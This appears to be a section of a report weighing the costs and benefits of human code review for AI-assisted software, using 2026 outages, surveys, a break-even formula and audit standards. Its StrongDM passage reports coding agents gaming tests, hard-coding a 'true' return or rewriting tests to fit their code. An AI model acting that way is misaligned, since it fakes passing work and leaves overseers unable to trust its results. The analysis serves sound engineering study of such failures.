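Publicly reported incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Journalists mostly cover outages that were large or may have involved AI, and companies choose how much to publish about the cause.

Incident reports are useful for working out which check could have stopped a particular fault. This requires knowing who or what made the change, which checks it passed, and what a reviewer could have seen. The change may not have been reviewed, the review may have failed to stop a fault that a reviewer could have found, or the fault may have been impossible to find by reading the change.

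| Incident, 2026 | Who or what made the change | Checks that missed the fault | Could human review have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's online shop, March | People, according to Amazon, in one case after bad advice from an AI tool | Unknown | Possibly, if the reviewer knew the advice was out of date |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March | Unknown | Human and AI review, several kinds of test, use by staff | Reviewers read the change and missed the fault |
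| Claude Code's length limit, April | Unknown | Weeks of internal testing | Probably not |
| Microsoft 365, November | Unknown, with no reported link to AI | Load tests, staged release | Possibly, but a better load test was more likely to |
| US air traffic network, November | A contractor replacing equipment | Unknown | Code review was irrelevant |
| Banks and the NSA, November | Unknown, though AI had reportedly found the flaws being fixed | Unknown | Unknown |

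### Amazon's disputed retail outages

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages for about six hours. Amazon blamed a faulty "software code deployment".

The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the infrastructure of Amazon's shop, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting, which would include a "deep dive" into the recent problems. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted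 changes" among the factors but did not specify which incidents the group would discuss. According to Rogelberg, the Financial Times also reported a new rule that would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Roytburg reports that the trend in the note went back to the third quarter and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions of the note. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell acknowledged that the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

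Amazon rejects much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

The two accounts of AI's role may partly describe different incidents. Amazon's statement covers a few outages over one week, while the deleted line was about a pattern over several months. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents even if Amazon is right about that week. The deletion is hard to interpret, since an employee might remove a line because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

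The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Amazon might have planned the rule and then dropped it, or Treadwell might have described a narrower measure than the newspaper understood. "Controlled friction" could include extra approval, but it could also mean slower releases or more automatic checks for all changes, not only AI-assisted ones. Amazon is therefore not a safe example of a company that brought back human review because AI code had failed.

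The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company stands by an earlier statement that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". Amazon has given no data that would let outsiders check this. It could settle most of the dispute by publishing who made each change and who approved it.

Amazon's distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice matters for choosing a safeguard, though Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company's cloud business, mocks it. If an engineer follows wrong advice and types the change by hand, a rule that covers only AI-authored changes would not apply. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes might apply, but only if the engineer mentions the advice. A senior colleague could then have stopped the change by reading it and recognising that the wiki behind the advice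 was out of date.

Amazon says its systems let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have", which points to a different missing safeguard, a limit on how far one mistake can spread. Such a limit, like a read-only account for an agent, works whether the mistake comes from a person, an AI tool or a hasty reviewer.

### Claude Code faults that passed every check

Anthropic has been more open about which checks failed. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and the company eventually found three separate causes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

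One was a bug in how the tool handled Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the tool was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it cleared reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less memory of its reasons. Users noticed that it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

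The change had passed multiple human and automated code reviews, two kinds of automated test, a further automatic verification step, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff, but none of these caught the problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or Claude wrote the change.

The checks that missed this bug probably weren't independent. Four independent checks that each caught 70% of faults would together miss only 0.8% (0.3⁴). But this bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so any test that didn't simulate a long break would have missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder for Anthropic to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even with users' complaints to work from, the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

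Anthropic later reran its AI review on the faulty pull requests. With access to all the relevant codebases, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company has since started adding support for extra codebases as context for its reviews. The test suggests that a better model can catch faults that earlier reviews missed, but it covered only one bug, chosen because the original reviews missed it. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound changes, and it sells both models.

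Code review was mostly irrelevant to the other two changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude thinks from "high" to "medium", because some users were waiting so long that the tool seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company thought was worth accepting for shorter waits. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A reviewer could have confirmed that the code worked as intended, but the problem was the decision to lower the default.

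On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Anthropic ran a wider set of tests only after the release, removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Someone could hardly have predicted that drop just by reading the instruction.

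Most of Anthropic's remedies therefore concern testing and release. They include a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, more gradual releases of changes that might reduce quality, and having more staff use the exact version that customers get. The company has also built tools that make it easier to review changes to the instructions.

### Microsoft's July fix and the FAA's router

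On 12 November 2026, many customers lost access to Microsoft's email and office services for almost 24 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the outage began at 16:20 UTC and ended at 16:10 UTC the next day. Microsoft traced the outage to an update it had made in July.

The update was a fix for an earlier problem on the gateway servers that direct network traffic to Microsoft 365. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update went through "safe deployment", a staged release that took several weeks to reach the whole world. Engineers saw no problems during the release or for more than three months afterwards. Microsoft had also run load tests, which check how servers cope with heavy traffic, but only on older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible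 to the fault.

In its final report, Microsoft (2026) identifies three conditions that together triggered the fault. Maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same gateways as email, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three at once. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had attributed the missing servers, nearly 14% of capacity, to "an unrelated issue from the previous day" rather than planned maintenance, so its understanding seems to have changed as it investigated.

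The failure then spread because the system redirected traffic from failed servers to healthy ones. With 14% of servers down, each of the others had to carry about 16% more traffic (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If total traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its normal share. Restarting servers didn't help much at first, because they failed again as soon as they received traffic.

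The servers stalled because many processes were waiting for the same locked resource. A very careful reviewer might have noticed in July that this could happen, but the fault only mattered in one configuration and under unusual load. A load test on current hardware would have been more likely to reveal it. Stronger barriers between regions could have kept the outage from spreading worldwide. Microsoft leaves gaps between groups of servers to prevent such spread, but they failed to stop this outage because of a separate problem.

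A study that looked for repairs only within 14 days of a merge, as He and colleagues did, would have counted Microsoft's July update as a success.

Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked this outage to AI, and that Microsoft has ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents. An AI tool could still have helped someone write the July update, but there is no evidence that one did.

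The day after the Microsoft outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights nationwide for more than four hours. The transportation secretary said a router "started flooding other routers" while a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so they offered no independent protection.

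Officials did not link the outage to the AI system for planning air traffic that the FAA had expanded nationwide three days earlier. Organisations now introduce AI tools so often that many outages will coincidentally happen within days of a rollout. Reviewing code would not have prevented this failure, but reviewing the maintenance plan might have, if the reviewer had asked what would happen to the backup.

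### Hurried patches at banks and the NSA

AI more plausibly played a role in other failures that month. On Monday 16 November, Chase customers had trouble with online banking and with Zelle, a service for sending money between accounts. The bank blamed a software bug (Dina, 2026, *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages*), which *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (Slashdot, 2026) places in "an on-premise hardware system". The fault also delayed transactions for customers of other banks, so what looked like several banks failing at once may partly have been one failure.

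Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified network had also failed, told members of Congress that rushed fixes for security flaws found by AI had caused the outages. This account comes from three people who spoke to The Washington Sun about private conversations, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that her own publication had not verified it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team gave Fortune a similar account. The best evidence is an on-the-record statement by Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, who attributed the recent problems to real-time security patching related to AI, as Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.

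Banks have some reason to prefer this explanation, because an outage sounds more excusable if it happened while they were protecting customers from hackers. Chase's public statement is consistent with it but doesn't confirm it, since a patch can introduce a bug. A bank could show whether the explanation is true of its own outage by publishing a report like Microsoft's, naming the patch and the tests it went through.

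Administration officials said the outages were not connected. They could be right even if hurried patching caused several of them, because organisations under the same pressure can make separate mistakes.

The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes further than the evidence. The sources said that AI had found the flaws, not that it had written the patches or chosen when to install them. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, partly blamed the age of the systems, saying that organisations were adding new technology "on top of really old computer systems".

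AI may have contributed mainly by increasing the number of changes. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose one fix in 1,000 takes down an important system. An organisation that installs 170 fixes a month would have such an outage about every six months. At 1,400 fixes a month, it would have more than one outage a month, even if it tested each fix as carefully as before. The comparison is rough because an organisation can install many fixes together and test them as one update. But if a large update breaks something, engineers will find it harder to tell which fix was responsible.

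Staff numbers have grown much less. Bank of America had 3,000 employees working on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model and hired 1,000 contractors, an increase of a third. If the work grows faster than the staff, people have to test each fix less thoroughly or leave known flaws open for longer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, told Fortune that teams don't always have time to test every update fully.

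Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, blames the approval step. He told Fortune that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If he is right, human approval took place but was ineffective, and a second approver with the same information would have added little. His explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's general opinion, not a finding about any of these bank outages.

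Unlike most software changes, a security patch can also do harm by arriving late, because attackers can use AI tools to find the same flaw. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. An outage caused by a rushed patch therefore does not by itself show that the organisation should have waited.

### The survey in which 81% reported an incident

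*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) describes a survey that covers many more organisations than a handful of incident reports. In it, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, surveyed 300 senior leaders in July and August.

The headline overstates the result. Respondents reported a "production incident or service outage", which includes failures much smaller than an outage. They linked it to their organisation's use of AI coding tools, but that link need not be causal, and it could include cases where an engineer acted on bad advice, as at Amazon. The article's summary describes this as four in five organisations having outages "as a result of AI code".

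Large organisations would produce a high figure even if AI-assisted changes were no riskier than others. If each change has probability $p$ of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in $n$ changes is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At Meta's rate of about two outages per thousand changes, an organisation that made about 830 AI-assisted changes in six months would have an 81% chance of at least one incident. With 100 changes, the chance would be about 18%. Undo surveyed large US and UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases, and many of them probably merge far more than 830 changes in six months. If Undo had asked the same leaders about incidents linked to human-written code, the share reporting at least one might well have been higher than 81%.

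The leaders' answers also depend on how well their organisations trace incidents, and few organisations in LeadDev's code review survey tracked defects that reached production. Without such records, a leader may blame AI for an incident because the team uses it heavily, or may not notice that an AI tool was involved.

The leaders also told Undo that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Undo sells debugging tools, so both results help its business, and neither has a comparison from before AI. Reviewers rarely understood every detail of their colleagues' code either, so the 35% would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for human-written changes.

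The 81% figure doesn't show whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than other changes. To find out, Undo could have asked each organisation how many changes of each kind it had merged and how many incidents each kind had caused. Even then, differences in the difficulty of the work could explain a gap between the two incident rates.

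## When removing review pays, and what it costs

Human review is worth having if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs in reviewers' time and delay. The case for removing it has five premises:

1. Review is what limits delivery.
2. It catches few serious faults.
3. Tests, AI reviewers and staged releases catch the rest.
4. Engineers can quickly see and reverse the failures that remain.
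5. A company can get review's other benefits, such as shared knowledge, in other ways.

The premises may hold for only some of a company's changes, so the company could be right to drop review for an internal tool but not for the checkout system.

### The break-even rule

Reviewing a change is worth the cost if

$$e \times p \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the change causes an incident if nobody reviews it, $e$ is the share of those incidents that review prevents, $L$ is the average loss from an incident, and $c$ is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. Suppose $p$ is 0.5% and $c$ is $60.

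| Loss per incident | Share that review prevents | Value of review per change | Worth $60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 30% | $30 | No |
| $200,000 | 30% | $300 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 5%, with hurried approval | $50 | No |

Careful review pays for itself when an incident costs more than $40,000, and hurried approval only when it costs more than $240,000. Hurrying saves some of the reviewer's time, but a two-day wait for approval costs the same even if the approval takes ten seconds.

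The least certain term is $e$, because experiments with planted faults measure how many faults reviewers find, not how many incidents they prevent. We don't know $p$ well either, because most published incident rates come from changes that people did review. If review at Meta prevents 30% of incidents, which is a guess, its rate of about two outages per thousand changes implies a $p$ of about 0.29%. A company can record how many minutes its reviewers spend, but the cost of delay is harder to estimate because it depends on the change. A day's delay in December could be expensive for a Christmas discount but costs almost nothing for a tidier log message.

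Google's DORA report *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives example dollar values for some of these terms. It models a company with 500 technical staff that invests $8.4 million in AI and gains $11.6 million in the first year, a return of 39%. It assumes a failed deployment takes four hours to repair at a cost of $100,000 an hour, so $L$ is $400,000. The report describes the whole calculation as a "high-uncertainty estimate" meant to start a discussion.

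Failures barely affect this return because the company deploys only about once a week. Its deployments rise from 50 to 56 a year and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, so it has 3.4 failures a year instead of 2.5, which costs an extra $344,000. If it deployed ten times as often and nothing else changed, the extra failures would cost $3.4 million and the return would fall to about 2%. In practice, more frequent deployments would probably be smaller and cheaper to repair.

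The return is also sensitive to review time. DORA calls the extra effort of checking AI-written code a "verification tax", but its model includes this effort only as part of a 15% drop in productivity over the first three months. If each developer had to spend one more hour a week on checking for the whole year, it would cost $2.2 million (2.5% of an $88 million payroll) and cut the return from 39% to about 13%.

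### Companies that ship without human review

StrongDM, a security software company, has published one of the most extreme policies on code review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), the company's chief technology officer describes a three-person team, formed in July 2025, whose members don't write code and follow the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

At first, the agents took shortcuts. They could pass a narrowly written test by making the code always return "true", or rewrite the test to match the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. Agents build the software, simulated users run through the scenarios, and an AI model helps judge what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy a real user. The team also built working copies of outside services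 such as Slack and Okta. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to test on the live services.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so we can't tell how well this works. Willison, an outside developer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an external testing team, which is expensive but effective (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026). He also says security software is the last place he would expect to find unreviewed AI code.

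The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI usage, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. At the illustrative $60 per review, that daily $1,000 would pay for about 17 human reviews, although the AI spending also covers writing the code.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment on a product for internal use, with some outside testers. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and its coding agent, Codex, wrote every line. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own changes, gets further reviews from other agents, and revises the code until they request no more changes. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

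The team seems to have dropped review because it couldn't keep up, rather than because it had measured what reviewers were catching. The codebase reached about a million lines, or roughly 670 per pull request, and each engineer merged 3.5 pull requests a day, so each would have had to read well over 2,000 lines a day to review everything. In an interview with Tessl, a software company, Lopopolo said he came to trust the quality of the code when pull requests began to outpace the team's ability to review them.

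### Premise 1: Review is what limits delivery

A good deal of evidence suggests that review is a bottleneck in AI-assisted software engineering. Nearly half of respondents to LeadDev's survey named review capacity as their biggest constraint. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites Faros data in which median review time rose by 441.5% as teams adopted AI, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

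However, removing one constraint raises output only until the next one limits it. Suppose the online shop's programmers can produce 20 changes a day, its reviewers can read 10, and its testers can test 12 in the running shop. Dropping review would raise output from 10 changes a day to 12, not 20. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. The team then let Codex start the app, operate it and read its logs, so agents could do more of the testing.

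A company can also reduce $c$ without removing review by getting reviewers to start sooner or by submitting less code. Osmani cites GitClear data in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. The two figures have different baselines, and GitClear attributes part of the 12% to stronger developers using AI more. But if much of the extra code adds little value, reviewers are spending time on unnecessary changes.

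### Premise 2: Review catches few serious faults

Most review comments concern how easy the code is to maintain, and Meta's experts thought that human reviewers would not have caught the faults behind RADAR's incidents. Reviewers can also conclude from experience that review achieves little. With the illustrative figures, careful review prevents an incident once in about 670 changes. Someone who reviews ten changes a week would prevent one about every 15 months, and would probably never know it. Those 670 reviews would cost about $40,000, far less than the incident if it would have cost $200,000.

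Review can therefore be worth paying for even if reviewers rarely catch anything serious. A better objection is that $e$ has fallen as reviewers have become overloaded, but a company could respond by reducing the load. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) describes review as tiring and most effective when people read small amounts of code at a time. It advises companies to monitor reviewers' workload and assign them applications they know. If each incident costs $200,000, raising $e$ from 5% to 30% would be worth $250 per change. A company that measured $e$ only while its reviewers were overloaded might wrongly conclude that review in general is worth little.

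### Premise 3: Tests, AI reviewers and staged releases catch the rest

If other checks stop most faults, $p$ falls and human review is worth less, especially if people catch the same faults as those checks. Suppose an AI reviewer prevents 60% of incidents, which lowers $p$ from 0.5% to 0.2%, and each remaining incident would lose the company $200,000. If a person would still catch 30% of what remains, human review is worth $120 per change, twice its $60 cost. If the AI reviewer has already caught most of the faults people are good at spotting, and a person would catch only 10% of the remainder, human review is worth $40 per change and the company should drop it.

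AI reviewers examine changes that people would have skimmed. Osmani reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%, counting the AI's reviews, and that engineers marked under 1% of its findings as wrong. That is very high precision, but it doesn't measure how many faults the tool missed.

Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four different AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani takes this as a reason to use two tools that work differently, and it is also a reason to doubt that any one of them catches nearly everything. If each tool had independently caught 70% of the faults, at least two tools would have flagged about 92% of them, but only 6.6% of the flagged places had flags from more than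 one tool. Either each tool missed many real faults or many flags were false alarms, though some of the lack of overlap could come from tools flagging the same fault on different lines.

StrongDM's hidden scenarios stop an agent from rewriting a test to suit its code, but someone still has to think of the right scenarios. If none includes a customer who removes goods from the basket, running them thousands of times an hour won't expose the shop's discount fault. Osmani argues that AI reviewers rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. A colleague who knows the basket code might notice it, but that is as much a reason to have them help write the scenarios as to have them read the code. Staged release could also miss the fault, because the fault causes no error messages.

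### Premise 4: Engineers can quickly see and reverse failures

Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that merging with few checks would be irresponsible in a team that produces little code.

Throughput seems to matter less here than $L$. The OpenAI product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, most of them colleagues who could report a bug and wait for the fix. A company could have the same throughput in a payments system, but an hour of wrong charges would be expensive however quickly an agent wrote the correction. Rollback cannot undo a data leak, and some faults, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, take months to appear.

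Rare disasters also make $L$ easy to underestimate. Suppose 99% of incidents cost $5,000 and 1% cost $5 million. The average is about $55,000, so with the illustrative $p$ and $e$, review is worth $82 per change, more than its $60 cost. But a company with 50 recorded incidents would have about a 60% chance of having seen only $5,000 ones. It would then estimate $L$ at $5,000 and value review at $7.50 per change.

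Unreviewed code can also do damage without causing an incident. Codex copied patterns already in the codebase, including poor ones, and Lopopolo's team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, an eight-hour Friday works out to about 27 minutes of cleanup per pull request, possibly as long as a decent review would have taken. The team later wrote its standards into the codebase and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how well the design of a fully agent-written system holds together over several years.

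### Premise 5: A company can get review's other benefits in other ways

Review spreads knowledge as well as catching faults. Osmani points out that teams used to learn how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes, without anyone planning it. If the checkout fails while the person who knows the basket code best is on holiday, a colleague who has reviewed changes to that code will probably find the fault sooner than one who hasn't.

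Lopopolo's team replaced some of this with documents in the codebase that cover the design, plans for larger changes and known problems. Automatic checks look for outdated pages, and an agent proposes corrections. Agents can use these documents immediately, but can't see what a colleague remembers or wrote in a chat. However, documents only help people who read them, and reviewing a change gives someone a reason to learn about that part of the system now. A company could test whether documents are enough by comparing how long teams with and without review take to repair unfamiliar faults.

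Someone who works alone loses much less by removing review than a team does. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who now ships about 40 pull requests a day by himself and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans and lets agents work on them for hours, and an automated gate checks the results before they merge. He knows what each change is for because he planned it. Osmani warns that a team with many users and an old codebase shouldn't copy him.

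Accountability is harder to replace with documents. Someone has to answer for a failure and have the authority to fix it, and as Osmani puts it, "you cannot page a model at 3am". A named owner for each service could fill this role without reading every change, but may then be responsible for code that no person has read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

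### Legal and audit requirements

Some companies can't base the decision to remove review on cost alone. An online shop that processes card payments has to follow the card industry's security standard, and if it is also listed on a US stock exchange, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires controls over its financial reporting.

The card standard requires companies to review their own software for security weaknesses and correct any they find before release, so deferred review alone isn't enough. But it doesn't require human review, because the review can be manual, automated or both. Only manual reviews must be done by someone who knows secure coding and didn't write the code, and then approved by management.

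As worded, this rule would let a company replace a second person's review with an automated process, but the company would have to show an assessor that the process looks for both known and emerging weaknesses. The standard's other rules on changes to live systems would also apply, and may require a person's approval.

US financial-reporting rules address separation of duties, which means one person can't both make a change and put it into production. Otherwise a programmer could, for example, send refunds to their own account and hide them from the company's books. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, lists control over program changes among the things auditors may rely on. If that control works, and a program that calculates revenue hasn't changed since the auditor last tested it, the auditor needn't repeat the test every year. A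 company that weakened its control over changes could therefore face more audit work even if nothing went wrong.

The passage doesn't specify how a company must control changes, so code review is only one option. A release system that programmers can't alter, and that accepts only changes someone else has approved, could also separate the duties. Coding agents make the separation less clear. If a programmer tells an agent what to build and then approves the result, one person still controls both steps. If agents do the approving, an auditor would probably want evidence that the programmer can't change the agents' instructions.

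A company also can't defend its approach just by pointing to a clean record. Under the PCAOB standard, a control's effectiveness "cannot be inferred from the absence of misstatements", and the auditor has to test it directly. Under the standard, a control is also deficient if the person performing it lacks the necessary competence, which could apply to a manager who approves code they can't read.

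Serious control failures can lead an auditor to issue an adverse opinion, which the company's investors will see. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) reports that in these cases, change-management failures often arise because the same people can develop and release software. The firm, which sells audits and advice, says that giving developers more autonomy over releases has led to more such problems, but doesn't say how many more.

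### How companies have tightened or redirected review

Amazon tightened sign-off by requiring peer review for production access, though it disputes reports of a further rule for AI-assisted changes to its shop.

Others have tried to spend reviewers' time where $L$ is largest. Osmani has AI tools sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones they rate as safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully himself. For a payments change, he recommends tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns the system. *Harness Engineering*, published on software developer Martin Fowler's website in response to OpenAI's account, similarly argues that the tools and rules around an agent should direct human input to where it matters most and needn't eliminate it.

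Osmani would also refuse to review a change until its author explains its purpose, supplies test results, and proves that someone ran the code. This moves some of the work from the reviewer to the author, who can usually do it faster.

DORA's report on returns recommends more automated testing and checks that nobody can skip, so that people don't have to inspect everything by hand. But it recommends keeping mandatory security reviews in which people discuss the code together, partly so that the team stays familiar with the code.

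Osmani and DORA advise making changes smaller. A reviewer is more likely to read 100 lines properly than 600, and if a small change fails, engineers have less code to search. But splitting a change can increase the delay. If reviewers take two days to start, a 600-line change waits two days, while six dependent 100-line changes submitted one at a time could wait twelve days in total. Smaller changes therefore work best in a team that reviews quickly.
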